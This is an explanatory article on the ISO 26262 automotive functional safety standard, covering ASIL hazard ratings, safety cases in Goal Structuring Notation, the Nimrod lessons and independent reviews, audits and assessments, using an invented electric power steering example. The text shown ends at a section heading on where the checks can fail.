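# The ISO 26262 safety case and its independent assessment, and their use as a model for AI

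## What ISO 26262 covers and how it rates a hazard

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, such as power steering, brakes and airbags, including the software that runs them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes it in twelve parts. The car industry adapted this voluntary standard from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. Functional safety here means only the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that malfunctioning electronics cause. To show this, a manufacturer has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. People with some independence from the project then have to check the work. This combination of a written argument and an independent check is the part of the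 standard that might carry over to AI. Before any of this, engineers rate how dangerous each possible failure would be, and the amount of argument and checking a system needs depends on that rating.

ISO published the first edition of ISO 26262 in November 2011. It includes ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2011), which covers the early "concept phase" of a project. The scope clause of the management part, ISO's *Road vehicles*, limited that edition to series-production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second edition, now in force, dates from December 2018. It added trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles, along with guidance on semiconductors, according to the foreword to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018). It still excludes mopeds.

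A third edition is in draft. On 14 October 2026 ISO opened twelve-week ballots on several parts, including Part 5 on hardware, Part 8 on supporting processes and Part 10, a set of guidelines. National standards bodies vote and comment on the complete drafts until early January 2027. Part 2 matters most for safety cases because it contains the rules for the safety case and for independent checks. The German standards body's project entry for Part 2, DIN's *Road vehicles*, shows a draft number for the same stage but no ballot date, so the status of Part 2 is less certain.

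In *Developments in ISO 26262* (2024), Ward, head of functional safety at the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, gave the fourth quarter of 2027 as the likely publication date. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from the training company Omnex, gives the second quarter of 2028. But Omnex also didn't expect the ballot drafts until late 2027, and the first of them appeared about a year before that, so Ward's older forecast may prove more accurate.

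### Malfunction, not poor performance

The standard covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics, including bad interactions between systems. It excludes electric shock, fire, smoke, radiation and similar hazards unless a malfunction directly causes them. It also excludes "nominal performance", ISO's term for how well a system does its job when everything in it works as designed.

A lane-keeping system illustrates the last exclusion. Suppose it mistakes a seam of tar for a lane marking and steers along it. ISO 26262 covers the hazard if a faulty memory chip corrupted the camera image. If the camera, chip and software all worked as specified but the design isn't good enough at telling tar from paint, the hazard falls under ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". A car can therefore satisfy ISO 26262 in full and still drive badly. A third standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers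 tampering by an attacker. Ward treats malfunction, inadequate design and attack as separate causes of unsafe behaviour, and a manufacturer has to consider all of them.

Malfunctions have two kinds of root cause. Random hardware faults include cracked solder joints and aging sensors. Systematic defects are mistakes in the specification, design or code, and they are present in every car that leaves the factory. Engineers can estimate how often a component will wear out, but they have no comparable failure rate for a mistake nobody has noticed yet. This largely explains why so much of ISO 26262 concerns how people work (who reviews what, how requirements trace to tests, how a team handles changes) and not only the product.

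### From item definition to release

Suppose a family car has electric power steering. A sensor measures how hard the driver is turning the steering wheel, a control unit works out how much help to give, and a motor on the steering column adds that much torque. The steering wheel always stays mechanically linked to the road wheels. In *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, Becker, Brewer and colleagues identify this link as a key element of this kind of steering. If the motor stops working, the driver can still steer, but with more effort.

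Work starts with the item definition. The "item" is the vehicle system, or combination of systems, to which the team applies the standard. The engineers write down what the item does, where its boundary runs, what it exchanges with the rest of the car and what they assume about its use. For the invented system, the torque sensor, control unit and motor are inside the boundary. The sensors that report the car's speed are outside, but a wrong speed signal can still upset the steering, so the engineers need to analyse that interface too. A steering system is easy to define as an item, but newer cars run many functions on a few central computers, and Ward asks what the item should be in those cars.

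The next step is the hazard analysis and risk assessment. The standard does not prescribe a technique for finding hazards. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Electric Power Steering System* (Becker, Nasser and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety regulator, used two. In the first, the team listed 27 functions of the steering system and went through each with seven prompts, such as "loss of function", "more than intended" and "incorrect direction". For instance, a torque sensor that reads the driver's effort in the wrong direction could send the car sideways. This gave 150 malfunctions, 91 of which could lead to a hazard. In the second, the team modelled the system as a set of controllers and looked for commands that would be unsafe in a particular context, such as adding torque when the driver is not steering. After merging the results, with help from a published industry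 example, the team had only four hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, because many different malfunctions affect the car in the same way.

A hazard is not yet something one can rate. Unwanted steering torque in a car park is a different matter from the same torque on a motorway. So the analysts combine each hazard with driving situations in which it could cause harm, and each combination is a hazardous event. They rate the events, and for every event that earns a safety rating they set a safety goal, a top-level requirement to prevent or mitigate it. The goal carries the event's rating. If one goal covers several events, it takes the strictest rating among them. The invented system has two:

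- prevent steering torque that the driver has not asked for;
- prevent sudden loss of steering assistance.

Safety goals specify what must not happen, but not how to prevent it. From them, engineers derive functional safety requirements, which describe what the system has to do, such as detect a fault, warn the driver, or move to a safe state. For the first goal, the invented system might need to detect when the motor's torque does not match the driver's effort, and cut power to the motor before the car leaves its lane. Becker and colleagues derived 125 such requirements from four safety goals.

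The two goals conflict, because cutting power to the motor also removes the steering assistance. However, a controlled shutdown with a warning is much less dangerous than a motor that steers by itself. The same study treats deliberate shutdown as a possible safe state, and counts loss of assistance as a hazard only when it is uncontrolled, for example when it happens suddenly and without warning.

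Part 4 of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) goes from technical safety requirements to the system's architecture, and separate parts then cover hardware and software. Engineers usually draw the whole process as a V, with specification and design running down the left side, from the vehicle to the single component, and testing running back up the right. The team tests components, then the assembled item, and finally carries out safety validation, which checks whether the item meets its safety goals in a real vehicle. A test may involve deliberately injecting a fault, such as a false torque reading in a bend, and observing what the car does.

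A chart from the US transport department's Volpe Center shows the first edition's sequence as validation, then a functional safety assessment, then release for production. The assessment is an independent judgement of whether the item has achieved functional safety. After release, the lifecycle continues through production, operation, service and decommissioning. Throughout the lifecycle, the standard requires documented results, called work products, such as the hazard analysis and the safety plan. These work products later supply much of the evidence for the safety case.

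### Severity, exposure and controllability

The analysts rate each hazardous event on three scales.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
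| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or death | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

Severity describes the harm to anyone involved, including people outside the car. One method in the standard uses the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades injuries from 1 to 6. Under this method, an event is S3 if it carries more than a 10% chance of an injury graded 5 or 6. Controllability describes whether the people involved, usually the driver, can avoid the harm by reacting in time. A pedestrian who can jump out of the way also counts.

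Exposure, the factor that causes the most confusion, measures how often the car is in the driving situation, not how often the electronics fail. Becker and colleagues rate motorway driving in heavy traffic E4 because it takes up more than 10% of average driving time. The hazard rating doesn't use any estimate of the failure rate. Analysts assume that the malfunction happens and ask how bad that would be, and their answer determines how unlikely the engineers have to make it.

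The three classes together give the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A (lowest) to D (highest) and determines how rigorous the rest of the safety work must be. Events below ASIL A are labeled QM, for quality management, which means that the manufacturer's ordinary quality processes are enough and ISO 26262 sets no safety requirements for these events. An event rated zero on any scale also needs no ASIL.

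For everything else, the standard provides a lookup table, and adding the S, E and C numbers gives exactly the same ratings. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. Of the 36 possible combinations, half are rated QM and only one, S3 with E4 and C3, is rated D. One step on any scale counts the same as one step on any other, so an event that is one class worse in severity but one class rarer in exposure gets the same rating.

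In the invented system, unwanted steering torque gets the maximum rating on all three scales. It could kill at motorway speed (S3), people often drive on motorways (E4), and a driver has little chance of overpowering a motor that suddenly turns the wheel (C3). The ratings add up to 10, so the event is ASIL D. Sudden loss of steering assistance could cause severe injuries (S2) in an equally common situation (E4), but most drivers can still turn a heavy wheel (C2). Those ratings add up to 8, so the event is ASIL B. Becker and colleagues reached the same two levels for their generic system. Their ASIL B rating depends on an explicit assumption that manual steering still works after the failure and is good enough to control the car.

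### How far one step moves the rating

Because the ratings are sums, changing one scale by one class moves an event with an ASIL up or down a level, unless it is already at the top.

| Event in the invented system | S | E | C | Sum | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted torque, as rated | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| Unwanted torque, if drivers can normally hold the car | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | C |
| Loss of assistance, as rated | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | B |
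| Loss of assistance, if it could well be fatal | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | C |
| Loss of assistance, if the wheel is too heavy for many drivers | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | C |
| Loss of assistance, if the situation is less common | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | A |

Engineers disagree by one level when rating some hazards. *Computation of Safety Architecture for Electric Power Steering System* (2020) argues that the rating for loss of steering assistance has shifted because steering racks now need more force to move and cars have more driver-assistance features, so a sudden loss may lead to a catastrophic accident. It also calls the standard's definition of controllability "not fully mature".

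A controllability rating of C2 or C3 is a claim about what ordinary drivers will manage in a second or two, and that depends on what they were doing just before. In comparing steering systems, Becker and colleagues distinguish drivers who are paying attention while the car steers itself from drivers who are not, and they call the difference crucial to a proper analysis. The same steering hardware could therefore deserve a higher ASIL in a car whose design encourages the driver to look away.

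Rare conditions lower the exposure rating, and can therefore lower the ASIL, even when they make driving harder. For unwanted steering in a car park with a few pedestrians about, Becker and colleagues assigned ASIL A in good visibility (S2, E4, C1) and QM in poor visibility (S2, E3, C1). The rating fell only because poor visibility is less common. This didn't change the hazard's overall rating, because a hazard takes the worst rating found in any situation, and unwanted steering was already rated ASIL D on the motorway.

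The worst-case rule helps less when analysts divide all the situations finely. The same study did not treat bends in the road as a separate factor for unwanted steering, and notes that doing so would probably have lowered the exposure class. If "motorway driving" is split into enough combinations of curve, weather and traffic, each one becomes rare enough to drop an exposure class, though the car and the danger are unchanged. The calculation can't reveal this, so the analysis needs a reader who knows driving and has no stake in a low rating. That is a good reason for the standard to require an independent review of the hazard analysis.

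## How to write the safety case

After rating the hazards and setting the safety goals, the engineers have to explain in writing why the design meets those goals. Clause 6.4.8 of ISO 26262-2:2018 requires a safety case that provides the argument for functional safety. The team should add work products to the case as the project generates them, so that some version of it exists long before the car is built.

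The first edition defined the safety case more narrowly, as an argument that the item's safety requirements are complete and satisfied by evidence from the work products. In a 2014 mailing-list thread, *Safety Case Standards and Experience*, engineers disagreed about what this meant. One thought it plainly called for an argument, while another thought it called for something weaker than other industries expect, because it covered only the requirements and not whether the item was reasonably safe. The weaker reading is harder to defend under the 2018 clause.

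Safety cases come from British industries in which one accident can kill many people. Nuclear operators wrote them early on. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended safety cases for offshore installations, and the government made them compulsory in 1992. The car industry adopted them late. *Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment* (Birch, Rivett and colleagues, 2013) called them a relatively new concept for many of the industry's safety engineers.

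Carmakers often buy their steering systems from suppliers. When several companies develop an item, its safety case can combine the customer's case with the suppliers' cases, and each company refers to evidence from its own work products. Birch and colleagues suggest dividing the argument at the functional safety concept, which sets out the functional safety requirements and the parts of the vehicle that will meet them. The carmaker argues from the hazards down to this concept, and the supplier argues from there down to hardware and software. In the invented steering system, the supplier would show that the control unit cuts power to the motor within a set time, and the carmaker would show that this time is short enough for this car.

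Suppliers often design a product years before they have a customer for it, so they have to guess some facts about the car it will go into. A steering supplier might assume that the car's speed signal is always either correct or marked invalid. If nobody at the carmaker checks this assumption, both companies can have a convincing safety case and the car can still be unsafe.

The standard does not prescribe a notation for the safety case, and it gives little help with the argument. The guidelines in Part 10 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) run to about eighty pages, of which the section on understanding safety cases takes up two at most. Birch and colleagues point out that every compliant item shares the same basic argument, although the standard never spells it out. The argument is that the risk is reasonable because the item meets its safety goals, that it meets them because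 of the functional safety concept, and so on down to single components and their test reports. Copying this outline into a document achieves little, because the hard part is explaining why each level is enough to support the one above it, and that explanation differs from one product to the next.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Many safety engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how people support claims strongly influenced it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British organisation for safety engineers, publishes the current definition, *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). GSN has six main elements.

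| Element | Shape | Content | Example for the steering system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The control unit detects a reversed torque reading |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below support the goal above | Argue over each way the sensor can fail |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Fault injection test report |
| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | Information the reader needs to interpret a claim | Item definition, issue 3 |
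| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left unsupported on purpose | The speed signal is correct or marked invalid |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for a claim or strategy | The sensor maker's data cover every known failure |

Solid-headed arrows lead from a claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows lead to context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows must not form a loop, because then a claim would support itself. An assumption applies to the whole argument beneath it, but a justification applies only to the element next to it. A hollow diamond under a goal shows that its line of argument is undeveloped, which is useful when the case grows along with the project.

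A solution refers to evidence and makes no claim, so SCSC's rules require a noun phrase, such as "fault injection test report". "Testing shows that the shutdown works" is a claim, so it belongs in a goal above the report. Separating the two lets a reader accept that the test took place but still doubt that it proves the claim. The test might have covered only dry roads, or an older version of the software.

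### The steering argument as a tree

The example below is part of an argument for the invented system's ASIL D goal, which is to prevent steering torque the driver has not asked for. The limits of 3 newton metres and 50 milliseconds are also invented.

- Goal 1: The risk from unrequested steering torque is reasonable.
    - Context: Item definition; hazard analysis with the ASIL D rating
    - Assumption: The speed signal is correct or marked invalid.
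    - Strategy: Argue that the torque limit is strict enough, that the design keeps to it, and that shutting down the motor is safe.
        - Goal 2: Drivers stay in their lane if unrequested torque never exceeds 3 newton metres for longer than 50 milliseconds.
            - Solution: Report on track tests with ordinary drivers
        - Goal 3: The design keeps unrequested torque within this limit.
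            - Strategy: Argue separately over random hardware faults and design mistakes.
                - Justification: Engineers can estimate a failure rate only for random hardware faults.
                - Goal 4: Random hardware failures break the limit less than 10⁻⁸ times per operating hour.
                    - Solution: Hardware failure analysis
                - Goal 5: The software cuts power to the motor within 50 milliseconds of a torque mismatch.
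                    - Solution: Fault injection test report
                - Goal 6: The software team used the methods that ASIL D calls for.
                    - Solution: Code review and test coverage records
        - Goal 7: Drivers can control the car after the motor shuts down.
            - Assumption: The mechanical link from the steering wheel to the road wheels is intact.
            - Solution: Report on driver tests without assistance

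Companies tend to leave out claims like Goal 2. Birch and colleagues give the example of an electric car that might accelerate by itself at low speed among pedestrians, an ASIL B event. The safety goal is that acceleration must not exceed what the driver wants by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than one second. A safety assessor could fairly ask why meeting that limit makes the risk reasonable. The answer is that within the limit a driver can still stop before hitting anyone, but Birch and colleagues say companies don't typically write such answers down.

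Goal 7 is harder to support than it looks. Birch and colleagues suggest testing a safe state by rating the car's behaviour in that state as a new hazardous event. If the rating is QM, the state is safe enough. Sudden loss of assistance in the invented system was rated S2, E4 and C2, which add up to 8, or ASIL B. If a warning and a gentler shutdown made the car simply controllable (C1), the sum would fall to 7, which is still ASIL A. To reach QM, the team would have to show that drivers in general have no trouble with the heavier wheel (C0), or that the worst outcome is a light or moderate injury (S1, E4 and C1 add up to 6). If the driver tests support neither claim, the team must change the design.

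### The hardware failure target

The figure in Goal 4 comes from Part 5 of the standard, which covers hardware and gives target values for how often random hardware failures may violate a safety goal (ISO, 2018). The target is below 10⁻⁸ per operating hour for ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ for ASIL B and C. Suppose a million cars have the invented steering system and each runs for 400 hours a year, for a total of 400 million hours. We would expect four violations a year at the ASIL D limit and forty at the ASIL B limit, which applies to sudden loss of assistance. Not every violation is a crash, since the motor could turn the wheel in an empty car park.

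These targets leave teams some leeway. ISO notes that they have no "absolute significance" and are useful for comparing a new design with existing ones. A team may instead derive its target from field data on a similar, trusted design, and a team that misses the target can still argue that the design is safe. If an item consists of several systems that could each violate the same goal, the team may give each system the full 10⁻⁸, provided the total for the item stays within 10⁻⁷. At that limit, the million cars would together violate an ASIL D goal forty times a year.

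The calculation also depends on how drivers behave. Some failures happen only when two faults are present at once, so the analyst has to estimate how long the first fault goes unrepaired. In ISO's example figures, drivers make an average of one trip before getting a repair if the warning light is red and twenty if it is amber. Twenty trips may be two weeks of commuting, and some drivers will surely ignore an amber light for longer than that.

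ISO 26262 sets no such rate for mistakes in software. Unlike a worn part, a coding mistake does nothing until a certain combination of inputs occurs, and then it affects every car in that situation in the same way. *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* explains that only a change to the design, the production process or the procedures removes such a fault. How often the triggering combination occurs depends on roads and drivers as well as the code, and nobody can estimate that frequency for a mistake they haven't found.

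Testing can't provide the number either. To show with 95% confidence that a constant failure rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, a team would need about 300 million hours of driving without a failure. All million cars would take nine months to drive that long, and a software update could make the earlier hours irrelevant. So the standard specifies methods for developing software, which become more demanding as the ASIL rises.

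### Arguments from process and from product

This is why the tree contains Goal 6, which is about how the team worked rather than what the steering does. Birch and colleagues call this a process claim, while product claims are about the item's behaviour. In *Process- and Product-based Lines of Argument for Automotive Safety Cases*, Martin, Krammer and colleagues distinguish the two by their evidence. A process argument depends on whether the required work products exist, and a product argument depends on what is in them. In their example of a hybrid car's battery, the process argument covers whether the team carried out the hazard analysis, mitigated the hazards, verified the analysis and had it independently reviewed. The product argument is that monitoring the temperature prevents overheating, one of the hazards in that analysis.

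The same document can serve in both arguments. In *Industrial Experiences of Building a Safety Case in Compliance with ISO 26262*, Dardar, Gallina and colleagues wrote parts of a safety case for the fuel gauge in Scania trucks. A truck that runs out of fuel without warning can stop in heavy traffic and lose its power steering. Having a hazard analysis helped show that the company had followed the process, and the content of the analysis helped show that the risk was under control. Scania already had test reports, simulations and a failure analysis for the gauge, but no ASIL ratings or safety goals, so Dardar and colleagues had to add them.

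Process arguments are much easier to produce. Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues, in *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*, convert the standard's process steps into claims almost mechanically, with the claim for a later step resting on the claims for earlier ones. This worked for 218 of the 349 core requirements they counted. The method doesn't help much with the claim that the design mitigates all hazards, which is useful only if the team has found them all. Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, so Chowdhury and colleagues ask for a supporting argument that competent people searched thoroughly and that further hazards are unlikely.

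A team can follow every step and still design a bad shutdown, so process arguments aren't enough for a safety case. Product arguments still depend on them, because a test report is only as believable as the people and tools that produced it. In the experience of Birch and colleagues, many safety cases concentrated too much on process, and the worst were bulky documents that did little more than restate the standard. They wrote this two years after the first edition, and practice may have improved since.

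### How safety cases fail

Some safety cases have plenty of evidence and no argument. Birch and colleagues describe carmakers who receive a large list of requirements and work products, with links to the safety goals but little or no basis for judging whether the design meets them. Only the engineers know the reasoning, so the carmaker has to get it from them in long question-and-answer sessions. These sessions often reveal unwritten assumptions, some of which should have been safety requirements. Someone at the carmaker can check the assumption about the speed signal if it is in the steering tree, but probably nobody will if the supplier's programmers merely take it for granted.

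The best-known failed safety case is the one for the RAF's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe aboard Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan, and the resulting fire destroyed the aircraft and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod's manufacturers had finished its safety case about eighteen months before the fire. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the Review in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that it left 40% of the risks without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed XV230. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel lay close to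 very hot pipes. The engineers and aircrew at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed.

The Review blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believe the conclusion tend to write a case that confirms it. Haddon-Cave warned that GSN can encourage this, since the diagram starts from the claim that the system is safe and everything below is meant to support it. He had also seen GSN drawings that were yards long, and he thought people took false comfort in complexity. He recommended shorter documents called "risk cases", and he wanted the people who fly and maintain the aircraft to have a major role in writing them. Version 3 of GSN offers another partial remedy by letting writers draw counter-arguments in the same diagram.

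The Nimrod's safety case covered a design several decades old, in an aircraft already in service, so a serious finding would have been very awkward. ISO 26262 instead calls for a carmaker's case to develop along with the design, while changes are still fairly cheap. But a car project also becomes expensive to stop as it proceeds. Tim Kelly, a York researcher whose list of common traps Haddon-Cave recommends, describes the "apologetic safety case", in which developers explain away a fault to avoid a redesign.

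Another of Kelly's traps is neglecting the safety case after release. A software update might change when the steering motor cuts out, or owners' complaints might show that drivers struggle with the heavy wheel, while the safety case still describes the car as it was at launch. Martin and colleagues propose four versions of the case to keep it current. The first comes with the functional safety concept, the second before engineers drive prototypes on public roads, and the third before release for production. The last comes just before customers use the car and covers field monitoring and maintenance.

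### Evidence that safety cases help

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable". His Review concluded that a Nimrod safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). This reply is reasonable up to a point, since a badly run test is no reason to give up testing. But it is very hard to refute, because if every safety case that misses a hazard counts as badly written, no accident can count against the method.

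SCSC accepts that drawing an argument in GSN doesn't make it true, but recommends the notation because it lets readers see the basis of a claim and challenge it. The UK defence ministry's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* treats GSN as optional and does not rank other approaches below it. Birch and colleagues report that writing out the argument helps engineers find gaps and lets assessors start earlier. Their report is useful because they do this work, but it rests on their own experience and one example, with no comparison group. Martin and colleagues likewise list the benefits of their method after applying it to a single battery system.

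Neither paper includes a controlled study of whether a GSN tree helps assessors find flaws. Such a study could give two groups the same steering evidence, with known flaws planted in it. One group would also get a GSN tree and the other an ordinary written report, and the researchers would count the flaws each group found.

Other researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. Rushby (2017), a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, points out that the aviation software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for its most critical level of software and 26 for Level D, and that it would be useful to know how much confidence a developer loses by skipping the other 45. The same question applies to the difference between ASIL D and ASIL A.

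The steering tree shows why the calculation is difficult. Suppose a reader is 95% confident in each of the five goals that rest directly on evidence (2, 4, 5, 6 and 7). If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five goals are true is about 77%. If the doubts overlap completely, perhaps because one unreliable laboratory ran all the tests, the chance is 95%. If they never overlap, it is 75%. All three figures leave out the chance that unwanted torque has a cause the team never thought of.

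*An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) examined twelve such techniques. Graydon and Holloway altered the proposers' own examples and found that the techniques could give implausible answers. They knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. The proposers had usually shown one example with a plausible result, and had not run an experiment or checked their technique against past systems. Researchers have since designed techniques to withstand these counterexamples, but such techniques can still be wrong about which systems are safe.

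## How the safety case is independently checked before release

Nobody has a reliable way to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves, so ISO 26262 relies on judgement. Before a car goes into production, people who did not do the safety work must examine the safety case and its supporting documents. The rules are in clauses 6.4.9 to 6.4.13 of ISO 26262-2:2018. An item's ASIL mostly determines how much checking it needs and who must do it.

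### Review, audit and assessment

Clause 6.4.9.1 calls these independent checks confirmation measures. There are three, although some web guides list a fourth. A confirmation review checks whether one key work product, such as the hazard analysis or the safety case, gives convincing evidence of its contribution to safety. A functional safety audit checks whether the team carried out the required safety processes. A functional safety assessment checks whether the whole item has achieved functional safety.

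In the invented steering system, a reviewer might read the hazard analysis and ask what supports the claim that most drivers can turn the wheel without assistance. An auditor might pick ten design changes and check whether the team followed its own procedure for each. The assessor would use both sets of findings but could still conclude that the motor shuts down too abruptly, since good documents and an orderly process don't guarantee safe steering.

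Engineers often confuse reviews, audits and assessments, and the terms used in the Chinese national standard make this worse, according to 42HOW's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a guide translated from Chinese. The guide describes reviews and audits as checking only whether the team followed ISO 26262, and the assessment as checking whether the result is safe. This slightly oversimplifies reviews. Under clause 6.4.10.3, the reviewer checks a work product's correctness, completeness, consistency and adequacy, and nobody can judge whether a hazard analysis is adequate without thinking about the hazards.

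Ordinary verification is the project's own check that a piece of work is right. For example, an engineer compares the shutdown code with its requirements, and a technician times the shutdown on a test bench. If the motor takes 70 milliseconds to cut out instead of 50, the team fixes the design and runs the test again. A confirmation reviewer reads the finished results and might notice that nobody ran the test on a cold day.

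### How independent the checker has to be

ISO 26262 defines four independence levels.

| Level | Is the check required? | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | No, but recommended | Anyone except the people who produced the work |
| I1 | Yes | Anyone except the people who produced the work |
| I2 | Yes | Someone who does not report to the same direct superior |
| I3 | Yes | Someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority |

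The standard has no "I4" level for outside organisations, although some web guides add one. A company can meet I3 with its own staff. For example, a steering supplier might have a central safety department with its own budget, whose head reports to the board. The head of steering development then can't give the checkers orders, take away their staff or overrule them to release the product.

Table 1 of the standard sets the level of independence for each check. The item's highest ASIL determines which column applies, so the steering system needs the ASIL D checks even though one of its two safety goals is only ASIL B.

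| What the checker examines | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis; hazard analysis and risk assessment | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Safety plan; functional safety concept; technical safety concept; safety analyses; safety case | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Integration and test strategy; safety validation specification | I0 | I1 | I2 | I2 |
| Processes (functional safety audit) | none | I0 | I2 | I3 |
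| The whole item (functional safety assessment) | none | I0 | I2 | I3 |

At the start, the team does an impact analysis to determine whether the item is new or a modified version of an existing one, and therefore how much earlier safety work they can reuse. The technical safety concept describes how the system's hardware and software will meet the functional safety requirements.

The requirements increase most between ASIL B and ASIL C. At B, a company can skip the audit and the assessment, but at C it must do both, and the checker has to come from outside the team. A disagreement over one class of controllability can therefore determine whether anyone has to assess the whole item. The extra requirements at C also give a team short of time a reason to prefer the lower rating.

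This makes the hazard analysis the most important document to check. Suppose the steering team wrongly decides that drivers can easily hold the car against unrequested torque, and rates the event C1 instead of C3. The sum falls from 10 to 8, which lowers the item from ASIL D to ASIL B. The safety case would then need only an I1 review, and the assessment would become optional. If the hazard analysis also needed a less independent review at lower ASILs, a rating that was too low would weaken the check most likely to catch it.

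Table 1 requires an I3 review of the hazard analysis at every level, even when every event is rated QM. A wrong QM rating is the most dangerous rating mistake, because the team would have no ISO 26262 safety requirements to meet and no later check would reveal the error. Table 1 also requires an I3 review of the impact analysis, probably for a similar reason. If a team claims that its new steering system is the old one in a different casing, it can reuse old evidence that may no longer apply.

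### A schedule for the steering system

The checks on the ASIL D steering system might run as follows, with the central safety department doing all the I3 work.

1. At the start of the project, a reviewer from that department checks the impact analysis.
2. During the concept phase, the department reviews the hazard analysis, the safety plan and the functional safety concept, all at I3.
3. Before system design begins, the company appoints an assessor and plans the assessment.
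4. During system design, the department reviews the technical safety concept at I3. An engineer from the brakes team, who has a different boss, reviews the test strategy and the validation specification at I2.
5. During hardware and software development, the department reviews the safety analyses and carries out the audit, both at I3. The assessor starts examining finished work.
6. After validation, the department reviews the completed safety case at I3 and the assessor finishes the report. Only then does the company decide on release.

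The standard is looser about dates than this list suggests. A review can start as soon as its work product is ready, as 42HOW notes, but the firm deadline is the release for production. A company could therefore leave the review of the hazard analysis until the last month before release and still comply, but correcting a rating that late might mean redesigning the control unit.

Suppose the supplier also makes a version for a very light car, with a motor so weak that almost any driver can overpower it. Unrequested torque is then rated S3, E4 and C1, which adds up to 8, or ASIL B, and no other event rates higher. The impact analysis and hazard analysis still need I3 reviews. The hazard analysis review matters a great deal here because the lower rating depends entirely on the claim that drivers can overpower the motor. A colleague from the same team can review any of the other seven work products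 in Table 1 that they did not help produce.

The audit and the assessment are only recommended for this version. If the supplier skips them, nobody outside the team has to judge the finished steering system. It may be cheaper to check both versions together. A note to clause 6.4.9.1 lets a company combine reviews and audits with the assessment for comparable variants of an item, and 42HOW suggests doing the same for relatively simple projects.

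### From assessment to release

Under clause 6.4.12.3, a company has to plan the assessment no later than the start of system-level development, carry it out progressively and finish it before release. Part 2 includes a sample assessment agenda for items with an ASIL D safety goal. The people and departments doing the safety work have to support the assessor and provide the necessary information.

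The assessor examines the work products in the safety plan, the processes, and whether the safety measures are appropriate and effective, as far as can be judged during development. Under clause 6.4.12.8, the assessor takes into account the results of the confirmation reviews and the audit, which avoids repeating them and leaves more time to judge whether the safety measures work.

Assessors decide how closely to examine each part of the safety case. The steering assessor might accept the hardware failure analysis after reading a sample of it, then spend a week on the claim that drivers stay in their lane as long as the torque limit holds, because most of the argument depends on that claim and the only evidence for it is one set of track tests. If all the test drivers were company employees under 50, the assessor would have good reason to ask for more evidence. This freedom means that two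 competent assessors could examine quite different things.

The assessor's report has to recommend one of three outcomes:

- **Acceptance.** The assessor judges that the item has achieved functional safety, and the company can go on to the release decision.
- **Conditional acceptance.** Functional safety is evident despite some open issues. For example, a test report might give the wrong software version, though the laboratory's records show that the right one was tested. The report sets out the conditions, and the company has to meet them.
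- **Rejection.** Perhaps the motor takes 80 milliseconds to cut out at −20 °C. The company has to start corrective action and then repeat the assessment.

Conditional acceptance is the easiest outcome to misuse. The assessor should reject the item with the slow shutdown, because a motor that exceeds its shutdown time limit in winter leaves real doubt about whether the steering is safe. But the slow shutdown is also an "open issue", so a project manager with a launch date might ask the assessor to list it as a condition and let production begin.

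Under clause 6.4.13, the person the company has made responsible for the release approves it, not the assessor. That person may approve production only if there is enough evidence to be confident that the item is functionally safe. The safety case and the reports from the confirmation measures supply this evidence. The release document includes that person's name and signature, the date, and the version and configuration of the item. If the steering later proves dangerous, investigators can see who accepted the evidence and which version it described.

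### Where the checks can fail

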